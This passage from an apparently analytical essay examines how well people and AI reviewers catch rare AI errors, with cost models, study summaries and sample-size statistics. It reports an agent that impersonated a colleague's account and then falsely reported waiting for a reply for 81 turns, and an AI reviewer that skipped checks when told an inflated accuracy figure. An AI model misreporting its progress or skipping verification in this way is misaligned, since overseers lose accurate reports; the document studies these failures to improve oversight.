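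When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it followed these costs closely. It checked nothing in three out of four reviews at a 2 percent error rate, every line in 54 percent of reviews at 5 percent, and every line in all reviews at 10 percent or higher. In 96 percent of all reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. The model had wrongly predicted a gradual change.

Lijo then gave the AI reviewer drafts that were wrong 30 percent of the time but told it the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. No wrong figures got through when it was given the true rate. Whenever an error got through, the reviewer had not opened a line that would have exposed it. Also telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then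 checked nothing.

Lijo states that the test provides no direct evidence about people. The reviewer was one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, and one would expect it to follow them. The test is also uninformative about rare errors, since none of the drafts at 2 percent and only one at 5 percent contained an error. It is more useful as a warning to people who use one AI system to check another, because an inflated accuracy figure in the reviewer's instructions can stop it from checking.

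### Learning from errors that hardly ever happen

The worker in Lijo's model knows the AI's error rate, but most reviewers have to estimate it from their own experience, which can mislead them when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per item, about 90 percent of people who review 100 items will see no errors. About 9 percent will see one, which would suggest an error rate of 1 percent, ten times the true rate.

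People can't tell how rare errors are from a clean record. At an error rate of 0.01 percent, about 99 percent of people would see no errors in 100 items, and at 1 percent, about 37 percent would see none. People also learn only from the errors they notice. If clerks each check 100 invoices with a 1 percent error rate and catch 80 percent of the errors, about 45 percent of the clerks will notice no mistakes.

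Those clerks would conclude that checking isn't worthwhile, although at a 1 percent error rate it is worth twice what it costs. Once they stopped, they would see no more errors and so have no evidence that they were wrong. A clerk who noticed two errors in 100 invoices, and so thought the AI worse than it was, would keep checking and gradually learn the true rate. Experience therefore corrects excessive distrust but not excessive trust, which is the more expensive mistake in Lijo's model. Over a few seasons, an office could gradually stop checking without anyone deciding that it should.

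Workers need a long time to become confident from experience alone that checking is unnecessary. Lijo calculates that a worker must check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors to be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. For the clerk's threshold of 0.5 percent, the figure is about 600 invoices.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied how people respond to errors they can see. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions, of which one, three or five failed. The failures came on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it produced the right diagram.

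| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the bid of someone who cared only about the average payout and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration. Participants bid less after seeing more failures, but they bid only 6 cents less after five failures than after one, compared with 20 cents less in the last column. They had to write their own descriptions, so some of their caution may have been about their own ability rather than the tool's.

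Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because they are more surprising. If this result applies to office work, a clerk will not become much more careful after an AI gets a simple invoice wrong than after it gets a difficult one wrong. But the researchers measured willingness to use a tool, and people may react differently when they decide how carefully to check its output.

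The lowest error rate in the experiment was 10 percent, and the method would not work for much lower rates. By the same calculation as in the table, an AI with an error rate of 0.1 percent is worth less than half a cent more per task than one with an error rate of 1 percent, and the study could barely detect a difference of 2 or 3 cents. Participants also saw every failure clearly, but users of a highly accurate AI may not.

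An error that people do notice may affect them only briefly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated probabilities and could revise their estimates after an AI recommendation. After a recommendation that must have looked obviously wrong to them, they revised their estimate on the next task in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise. The study calls this evidence only suggestive, since the apparent mistakes were concentrated among people who rarely revised their estimates. If the effect is real but fades after a few tasks, it will rarely influence a clerk who notices one error in every thousand or more invoices.

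### The total error after review

Reviewers also spoil correct outputs, so the catch rate alone cannot show whether review helps. If the reviewer corrects every error they catch, and every false override produces a wrong result, the share of final results that are wrong is

p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f,

where c is the catch rate and f the false override rate. The first part of the sum is escaped errors, and the second is errors that the reviewer has added.

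Much of the worry about very accurate AI is that people will stop checking, so that more errors get through than before. But the number that get through can't exceed the number the AI makes. Suppose the AI's errors fall from 100 to 10 in 10,000 invoices. A clerk who used to catch 70 of the 100 let 30 through, and would now let through only 10 even by approving everything unread. More errors can get through than before only if the clerk used to miss fewer than 10, which means a catch rate above 90 percent. A clerk who used to catch 95 percent let 5 errors through, and will now let through more if that catch rate falls below 50 percent.

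Few of the experiments found catch rates as high as 90 percent for rare failures. In Foroughi and colleagues' study, 34 percent of people noticed the automation's miss, and pilots noticed 68 percent of unexpected events. If a firm's reviewers catch errors at those rates, a tenfold improvement in the AI will reduce escaped errors even if the reviewers then stop checking. The risk that escaped errors will rise is greater where review is excellent, for example where several people check the same document independently.

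A small improvement in the AI can increase escaped errors more easily than a large one. If errors fall by a factor of n, escaped errors can rise only if the old catch rate was above 1 − 1/n. That threshold is 90 percent for a tenfold fall and 50 percent when errors halve. In the earlier example, errors fell from 0.6 to 0.4 percent, a factor of 1.5, so the threshold was 33 percent. The clerk's catch rate of 80 percent was well above that, so escaped errors could increase substantially.

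The second break-even condition concerns whether review is worth having at all. Review reduces the total number of errors only if p × c is greater than (1 − p) × f, so that the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. For a reviewer who catches half of the AI's errors, the limits are:

| Error rate per output | Errors caught in 10,000 outputs | Highest false override rate at which review still helps |
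|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 5.6% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.05% |

For review to help when the AI's error rate is 0.1 percent, the reviewer must wrongly change no more than about one in 2,000 correct outputs. People can be that restrained in an easy task. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, when targets were rare, people raised false alarms on 0.06 percent of pictures and found 69 percent of the targets. Those rates would be just good enough for review to help. But in the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, people rejected about 18 percent of the AI's correct judgements, which would have to fall by a factor of several hundred.

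An objection does less harm if it leads to a second look instead of an immediate change. If the clerk returns doubtful invoices to a colleague who confirms the real errors and recognises nine out of ten false alarms, then at an error rate of 0.1 percent the clerk can object to about 0.5 percent of correct invoices before review does more harm than good. The extra time this takes has to be included in the time spent checking.

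False overrides also raise the error rate above which checking saves money. In the clerk's example, suppose the clerk wrongly changes one correct account in 1,000 and each such change costs the firm $500, as much as a missed error. A check then costs about $2.50 instead of $2, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.62 percent.

### Errors that cost more than others

All these calculations treat errors as equally harmful. An average cost of $500 per error could mean that every error costs about $500, or that most cost very little and a few are ruinous. The average is enough for the checking rule only if the reviewer catches small and ruinous errors equally well.

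Suppose that of every 100 errors, 90 cost $100 each and 10 cost $4,100 each, so the average is still $500. The clerk still catches 80 of the 100, but 78 of those are $100 errors and only 2 are $4,100 errors. Checking now saves $160 per error instead of $400, so it pays only above an error rate of 1.25 percent.

People do seem to miss errors of this kind. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they checked a detailed list of the agent's steps. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. In the checking rule, this corresponds to less effort per check with about the same chance of finding the error. The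 extra confidence could lead people to check less than they should.

The cost of an error also varies from one output to the next, often in ways a reviewer can see in advance. If assigning a very large invoice to the wrong account would cost $50,000, the clerk's check is worth making at any error rate above 0.005 percent, or one invoice in 20,000. A firm whose AI is 99.9 percent accurate could therefore sensibly stop checking most invoices and still check every large one. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a related suggestion to automate the decisions in which the AI is confident and send people the harder ones.

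### Growing volume

Firms tend to use a good AI system for more work, so the number of errors people miss can grow even as the error rate falls. If an AI processes 10,000 invoices with an error rate of 1 percent, and people catch 70 percent of the errors, they miss 30. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent and the firm gives the AI other paperwork, for a total of 200,000 items, people miss 60 errors at the same catch rate.

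The catch rate is unlikely to stay the same, because the clerk's hours are limited. A clerk with 1,000 hours in a season who spends a minute on each invoice can check 60,000 of the 200,000. Even if those checks find 80 percent of the errors they cover, the overall catch rate is 24 percent, and about 150 errors escape. The clerk still checks each invoice as carefully as before, so tests on individual invoices would not reveal any bias.

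*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends this argument. The amount of work done by AI agents can grow like industrial production, but human oversight cannot, so the share of the work that people can verify eventually approaches zero. The paper also warns against relying on AI to check AI, because if both systems tend to make the same mistakes, the measured share of verified work can look stable while more errors get through.

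*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that better accuracy reduces only part of the human workload. Someone still has to act on each output that the firm accepts, and this work grows with volume however accurate the AI is. Each error can also become more expensive to find, since people must check more outputs to find one when errors are rare. At the clerk's $2 per check and 80 percent success rate, finding one error costs $250 at an error rate of 1 percent and $2,500 at 0.1 percent. The low-prevalence effect would raise the second figure further, to $5,000 if the clerk found only 40 percent of the errors.

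## How current AI errors are distributed and why they are hard to notice

The calculations so far used a single error rate for everything a person checks. Real systems fail more often on some inputs than on others, so a reviewer can see errors much more or much less often than average.

### Average accuracy and the error rate a reviewer meets

Suppose 9,800 of the clerk's 10,000 invoices are routine and 200 are in foreign currencies. The AI gets 0.5 percent of the routine invoices wrong (49 errors) and 25 percent of the foreign ones (50 errors). It is 99 percent accurate overall, but about half of its errors are in 2 percent of the invoices. A clerk who handles only foreign invoices works with an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, like the aids in many of the older experiments, while one who handles only routine invoices sees about one error per 200 invoices.

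The average error rate also doesn't show which invoices are worth checking. At the earlier costs, a $2 check saves about $100 on a foreign invoice but only $2 on a routine one, which just covers its cost. The clerk may not learn this difference from experience alone, since participants in Foroughi and colleagues' study looked about equally often at displays that failed at very different rates.

Accuracy can vary even more between real tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on material from nine sources. It answered 98.3 percent of short factual questions correctly and 80.6 percent of questions about long stories. It was right 57.8 percent of the time when judging whether an AI agent in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

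### When most of an AI's alarms are wrong

A tool that looks for something rare can be 99 percent accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, or 0.1 percent. The tool flags 99 percent of the fraudulent payments and correctly leaves 99 percent of the honest ones alone:

| Tool's answer | Fraudulent payments | Honest payments | Share of these answers that are wrong |
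|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1,098) | 99 | 999 | 91% |
| Not flagged (98,902) | 1 | 98,901 | 0.001% |

Of the alarms an investigator receives, 91 percent are errors. An investigator who dismissed every alarm without reading it would stop all 999 errors, for a catch rate of 100 percent, but would also let all 99 detected frauds through. The false override rate is therefore the more important measure for this job. Real frauds make up 9 percent of the alarms, and Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed a quarter of targets at a similar prevalence, so an investigator could easily dismiss some genuine alarms.

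Checking all the unflagged payments at $2 each would cost almost $200,000 and find at most one fraud.

People may also overestimate how often an alarm is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. If 1 percent of women have cancer, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy women, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have cancer. Physicians often mistake the 80 percent for the chance that a patient with a positive test has cancer.

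Their own experiment tested an AI whose errors lean in one direction. They trained one version of a diagnostic tool on balanced data and another on data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if a developer collected the data during an outbreak. Forty-six people used both versions online to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change it.

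The unbalanced version disrupted people's sense of when to follow the advice, while the balanced version improved it over time. The imbalance and people's neglect of how common each disease is also reinforced each other. The participants were laypeople with a difficult task, so specialists might learn to discount a tool that diagnoses dengue too often. But the result suggests that people don't automatically work out which kind of error an AI makes more often, even when the pattern is regular.

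### Sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure

Under confidence routing, a system accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 invoices, and a clerk checks only the 200 with the lowest confidence, which contain 40 of the errors. One in five of the clerk's invoices then has an error. A clerk who catches 70 percent of these errors stops 28. A clerk who checked all 10,000 invoices and caught only 30 percent of the errors, because they were so rare, would stop 30. Routing would stop nearly as many errors with a fiftieth of the checks.

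Xu and colleagues tried this with more than 420 people recruited online. The model answered each question 20 times and rated its own confidence each time. The researchers then selected the questions with the lowest confidence, usually a tenth of those from each source. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 selected questions in the test set, or 62 percent. A person who receives such questions is therefore no longer looking for rare errors.

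Some participants answered these questions without help. Others saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| AI's own answer | Accuracy of people without help | Accuracy of people who saw the AI's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The improvement where the AI was right is well established, but the 5.3-point improvement where it was wrong could be due to chance. People adopted an AI suggestion 77 percent of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Those who saw the suggestions answered 38.3 percent of the questions correctly, only slightly more than the 37.7 percent the AI got right alone.

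Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The evidence for that is mixed, because seeing the AI's suggestions did not lower people's accuracy on the questions it got wrong. Many of those questions were too hard for the participants, who were right on fewer than one in five without help. The suggestions did clearly cause harm on 15 of the study's 191 low-confidence questions, where most people answered correctly without help but the group that saw the AI's two suggestions, both wrong, answered incorrectly. Specialists might do better on the hard questions, which are the ones a firm would employ them to answer.

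Better reviewers also can't catch the errors the AI makes confidently, because routing never sends those to a person. The AI got roughly 296 of the 952 test questions wrong, and about 220 of those errors were outside the group selected for human review. This is partly because people saw only 122 questions, so even a perfect selection could have shown them at most 122 errors.

The benefit of having people check the AI's low-confidence answers depends partly on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Across the low-confidence questions from all sources, the best confidence measure gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 81 percent of the time. On the three sets of transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone, all the measures did about as well as chance. The AI was wrong on about 40 percent of one set while remaining highly confident.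 Using confidence to choose which of these transcripts people check is little better than choosing at random.

Showing people the AI's confidence may make them even less likely to catch a confident error. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. Participants did this even though they generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

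Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in an experiment that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. For an AI that is more than 99 percent accurate, this would mean that nobody checks most of its output.

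### Errors with no outward sign

In the monitoring experiments, a failure appeared as a gauge reading outside its normal range, and participants knew where the gauges were. Some AI errors are almost as easy to see. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed participants photographs beside copies in which an AI had apparently highlighted everyone it detected. Anyone could spot a missed person by comparing the two pictures. Yet participants' ratings of the AI depended most on how close people were to the tracks, which participants had been told the AI could not take into account.

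A language model's errors are usually in sentences as well-formed as those around them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) divides the errors in AI-assisted legal drafting into two kinds. The first kind, such as an invented citation or a misquoted source, is present in the text, and a lawyer can check it against a legal database. The second kind is an omission. If the draft leaves out a binding precedent, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, and a lawyer can find it only by doing the research again, which takes nearly as much work as the AI was supposed to save.

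Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that omissions made up 54 to 86.3 percent of the errors in three published audits of AI-written medical notes. Their own audit of 565 notes by three commercial products found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent. Because that rate is per note, the error rate per sentence could still be low. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A doctor who remembered the call would know this was wrong, but a colleague reading the note later would have no reason to doubt it.

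Fox and colleagues mainly tested AI judges, which check a note against its transcript for errors. They showed each judge a flawed note and a correct version of it, and measured how often the judge scored the flawed one lower. The judges did so 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when something was missing (chance is 50 percent).

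The results improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the correct ones. That catch rate is still low, but the improvement fits the finding that people search better for specific objects than for anything in a category. A human reviewer with a list of facts to confirm would also have something definite to look for.

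It is less clear that people are as bad at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Physicians know what a note on chest pain should contain, so they may notice when something is missing. The clerk likewise knows that an invoice should have a tax number, but that kind of knowledge doesn't help with a duplicate that the AI failed to flag.

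### How automatic checks make the remaining errors harder

Errors that reach a person have often passed other checks first. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working system of AI agents with 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Nearly all of these tests and checks passed during most of the system's silent failures. The best single detector was a person who looked at the product as a user would. The paper acknowledges that its figures are partly circular, since it collected the failures that tests had missed.

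The same selection happens wherever software catches the easy errors. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 invoices, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are subtle, and the clerk catches 90 percent of the obvious errors and 20 percent of the subtle ones. The clerk stops 83 of the 100 errors. The firm then adds an automatic check that removes all the obvious errors, which raises accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent. The clerk now stops 2 of the remaining 10 errors.

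The catch rate has fallen from 83 to 20 percent, and someone comparing the two figures might blame complacency, although the clerk is as attentive and skilled as before. The firm is still better off, because 8 errors escape instead of 17. The loss of easy errors is therefore another reason to expect lower catch rates at high accuracy, separate from the low-prevalence effect and the decision to check less. The size of the drop depends on which errors disappear first, and an improvement that removed easy and hard errors in equal proportion would not cause one.

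### Checking the work of AI agents

An agent can make an error long before its result is visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures depend on the AI annotator's judgement, and because they cover only failed runs, they don't show how often agents fail.

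In one run they describe, the agent was told to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each report would have looked reasonable to a supervisor, because the mistake was visible only in the earlier steps.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch such errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work. But people may not use the steps well even when they can see them. In the first of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. Of 31 attempts that ran to completion, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three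 items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the browser showed two.

In the later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Each study had only 12 people, so the numbers are rough, but a plausible account of the agent's steps seems to reassure people much as a plausible answer does.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the provided tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

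Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. Most of them did check the code, as a count of how far they got in the 71 tasks shows:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the provided tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

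In two further tasks, participants fixed the defect without running a check aimed at a specific risk. One silent defect was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could run the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its own work, and see nothing wrong. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, but someone had to think of testing refunds.

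Participants rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it. An employer would therefore learn more from how long a reviewer spends than from how confident the reviewer feels, but time is also an imperfect guide, because finding and repairing a defect takes time.

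The experiment offers a hint that a visible failure makes people more alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. An AI that is 99 percent accurate per task would typically produce dozens of correct results between failures, so any extra alertness would wear off long before the next one. But the 1 in 11 figure came from only six people, and overall, participants fixed about 40 percent of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

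Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so the rarity of errors can't explain why participants missed so many of them. Catch rates ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Evidently the kind of error mattered a great deal even when errors were common.

### Teachers who left a wrong grade in place

Specialists also leave errors uncorrected, and are more likely to do so when they believe an AI made them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked teachers to review a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers randomly varied whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labeled as coming from a person or an AI.

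In a study described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed grades, some of them labeled as coming from an AI. They corrected lenient grades about equally often whether or not the label named an AI, but corrected harsh grades less often when it did. This increased the study's measure of unfairness in the revised marks by 22 percent. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

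These teachers had not seen a run of correct grades from the AI that could have made them complacent, so their deference must have come from beliefs they already held about AI. The direction of an error could also matter in an office. A clerk might readily overrule an AI that approves a doubtful payment but accept its decision when it wrongly blocks a payment, because blocking looks careful.

### Which experiments fit which kind of review

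None of these recent studies tested people on rare errors. Most of the items that people checked were wrong:

| Study | What people checked | Participants | Share of items with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code by an agent | 36 | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues, low-confidence questions | Two suggested answers to each question | 46 | 62% |
| Goulas and colleagues | A grade for student work | more than 1,300 | 100% |

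Some experiments show how people deal with fluent, plausible errors that are common. The search experiments and the single-failure experiments cover rare errors, but most of those errors are visible. A clerk who has to approve each output of a very accurate AI faces errors that are both rare and plausible. The experiments on rare errors are the better guide to that job, but the clerk may catch fewer errors than people did in those experiments when an error has no outward sign.

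The older experiments, with aids that were right 70 to 95 percent of the time, apply quite directly to a clerk who sees only the AI's uncertain cases. In the invoice example, the AI was wrong on 20 percent of the cases the clerk saw, which is within that range. With an error rate of 62 percent, as in Xu and colleagues' study, the AI is less reliable than the aids in most of those experiments, and the clerk might do better to answer before looking at its suggestion. Findings about reviewers don't apply to the confident cases, because no one reviews them.

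For people who investigate alarms about something rare, such as fraud, the relevant research is on alarms and on when people reject correct advice. Schuler and Yang found that people are less likely to act on alarms when fewer of them are real, which would mean that real frauds go uninvestigated.

If an agent is 99 percent accurate per step and its errors are independent, about 63 percent of its hundred-step tasks will contain a mistake. A supervisor who reviews only finished tasks therefore encounters errors about as often as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did. Those participants caught 39 percent of errors, which is a more relevant catch rate here than any from a search for rare targets. A supervisor who approves each step separately encounters only about one error per hundred steps.

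Many people will do more than one of these jobs on the same day. If a clerk trusts the AI equally in all of them, as Foroughi and colleagues suspected of their participants, a morning of uncertain cases could keep the clerk checking routine invoices more carefully that afternoon, but the long run of correct invoices could make the clerk too trusting when the uncertain cases return the next morning.

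## How many reviewed items a catch-rate estimate needs

An employer could measure the catch rate on the job instead of relying on other people's experiments. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare, because only the items the AI gets wrong can show whether the clerk catches errors. Correct invoices show only whether the clerk rejects good proposals.

### Why the number of errors matters

Researchers usually report a measured rate with a 95 percent interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For a catch rate c measured on n independent errors, the interval extends on either side by roughly

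1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) / n).

The number of items reviewed does not appear in the formula. If the catch rate is near 50 percent, 100 errors give a margin of about 10 points either way, and a margin of 5 points takes 385 errors. The time needed to meet 385 errors depends on the error rate, p:

| Error rate per item | Items needed for 385 errors | Hours at one item a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,850 | 64 |
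| 1% | 38,500 | 642 |
| 0.1% | 385,000 | 6,417 |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the measurement takes one person about three and a half years of full-time work. Accepting a margin of 10 points would cut this to about 1,600 hours. A catch rate of 50 percent requires the most errors to measure, while one near 90 percent requires 139 errors for a margin of 5 points.

A season of 10,000 invoices at 99.9 percent accuracy contains about ten errors. If the clerk stops seven of them, the interval for the clerk's catch rate runs from about 40 to 89 percent. This interval uses Wilson's method because the approximation above is poor for small samples. A clerk whose true catch rate is 50 percent would stop seven or more out of ten in about one season in six, so a manager could easily mistake that clerk for one who catches 70 percent.

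The same season includes about 9,990 correct invoices, enough to estimate the clerk's false override rate precisely. If the clerk rejects 1 percent of them, the margin of error is only 0.2 points. An employer could therefore have excellent data on how often reviewers reject correct output but almost none on how often they catch errors.

### Comparing two catch rates

Detecting a difference between two catch rates takes more errors than measuring one rate, because both rates are uncertain. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. At that power, distinguishing a catch rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent takes about 390 errors in each condition. If the AI makes errors on 0.1 percent of items, the two conditions together need about 780,000 items, or 13,000 hours of review at one minute per item.

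Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. In the air traffic experiment by Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, for example, working highlights had an 8-point benefit. If about half of people miss such a failure, a study would need roughly 600 people per group, rather than 48, to detect that difference with 80 percent power.

Some questions are no more expensive to answer at very high accuracy, though. Take the two rules used earlier to extend invented catch rates, the straight line and the logarithmic curve. If researchers knew exactly the catch rates at 70 and 95 percent reliability from which both rules start, telling the rules apart with 80 percent power would take:

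| Reliability of the aid | Gap between the two predictions | Errors needed | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | about 2 points | about 4,300 | about 29,000 |
| 99% | about 7 points | about 355 | about 35,500 |
| 99.9% | about 20 points | about 47 | about 47,000 |

Errors are rarer at 99.9 percent reliability, but the rules' predictions differ so much there that the study needs few errors to tell the rules apart. The total number of items to review is of the same order of magnitude in all three rows. The high-accuracy test is also more trustworthy in practice, because a slight mistake in either starting point could produce a 2-point gap but is unlikely to produce a 20-point one.

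### Several errors per reviewer

All of these figures assume that every error is an independent test. Ten errors reviewed by one clerk are not independent tests, because a careful clerk tends to catch most of them and a careless one tends to miss most. Ten answers from one person therefore provide less information about reviewers in general than one answer each from ten people.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between groups, here between people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the factor by which the sample must grow, called the design effect, as

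1 + ρ × (m − 1),

where m is the number of observations per group. With ten errors per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so the study needs about 1,080 errors instead of 385.

No one has established the right correlation for people who check AI output. According to the same guide, most correlations found in practice are between 0 and 0.20, so 0.2 is at the high end. If catch rates average 50 percent, a correlation of 0.2 means that individual catch rates have a standard deviation of about 22 points, which seems plausible for reviewers who differ in experience and in how much they trust the AI.

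The table shows what a 5-point margin takes with this correlation, at an error rate of 0.1 percent and one item a minute:

| Errors met per person | People needed | Hours per person | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 17 | about 6,400 |
| 10 | 108 | 167 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 81 | 1,667 | 135,000 |

Having each person review more items soon stops helping. Even if each person met an unlimited number of errors, the study would still need 77 people, because researchers would know each person's catch rate exactly but would still have to estimate the average from a sample of people. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a group is identical and measuring more than one of them adds nothing.

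The most efficient design is therefore many people who each meet about one error. But 17 hours of reviewing may be too short for habits to form, and in the longer experiments people's monitoring was still getting worse as they gained experience. An employer who wants to know how reviewers behave after six months needs a longer study, even though extra hours per person add almost no precision under the formula.

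Clustering also makes the estimate of false overrides less precise than it appears. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that, with 1,000 observations per group, a within-group correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard error about 3.3 times as large. The season's 9,990 correct invoices give a precise estimate of one clerk's false override rate but only weak evidence about other clerks.

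Groups are sometimes linked because they share people. *StudentBench (2026)* compares AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. Tutors taught several students and some students came back, so 102 of the 140 human tutoring sessions formed one connected group. The main comparison had only 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information is available for estimating uncertainty. The finding that the two kinds of tutoring were equivalent still held after correcting for this. An office where several reviewers share a supervisor, or consult each other about doubtful cases, could have the same problem.

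Correcting for clustering does not always change the conclusion. In *The Convention Gap (2026)*, a study of people and AI in a cooperative game, accounting for people playing together raised the standard error of one estimated gap from 0.84 to 1.18 points. The estimated gap was so large that the lower end of its interval stayed at or above 23.1 points.

The same study shows how testing the same people under more than one condition can help, because comparing people with themselves removes the differences between careful and careless people. Many participants played with two AI partners, and failed 14.4 percent of the time with one and 34.4 percent with the other. This difference was 17.5 standard errors from zero when the calculation accounted for the same people playing with both, but would have been only 6.3 if it had treated them as separate groups.

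Having each reviewer work with several AIs saves effort, but it could hide the effect of accuracy. In the experiments with several aids at once, people seemed to carry their level of trust from one aid to another. A reviewer who worked with both a 90 percent and a 99.9 percent accurate AI might therefore treat them alike, and the study would find no effect of accuracy because of its design.

### The same error shown to everyone

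Results also cluster by error, because some errors are easy for everyone to catch and others are hard for everyone. Testing 73 people on one error therefore gives good evidence about that error and little about any other.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) applied a correction of this kind to AI systems that review computer code. Each version of the system reviewed eight files three times each, and every file had a planted defect. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 reviews and another in 14 of 24. If the 24 reviews of each version are treated as independent tests, the p-value is 0.017. This means a difference at least this large would occur about 1.7 percent of the time if the two versions were equally good at finding defects, which is below the conventional 5 percent threshold for significance.

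The three reviews of each file were far from independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version, the system found the defect in all three reviews or in none. The weaker version's results imply a correlation of about 0.5 between reviews of the same file, so its 24 reviews gave about as much information as 12 independent ones. When Kwon compared whole files instead of single reviews, the p-value rose to 0.0625. In a second comparison, 18 against 9 defects found, it rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

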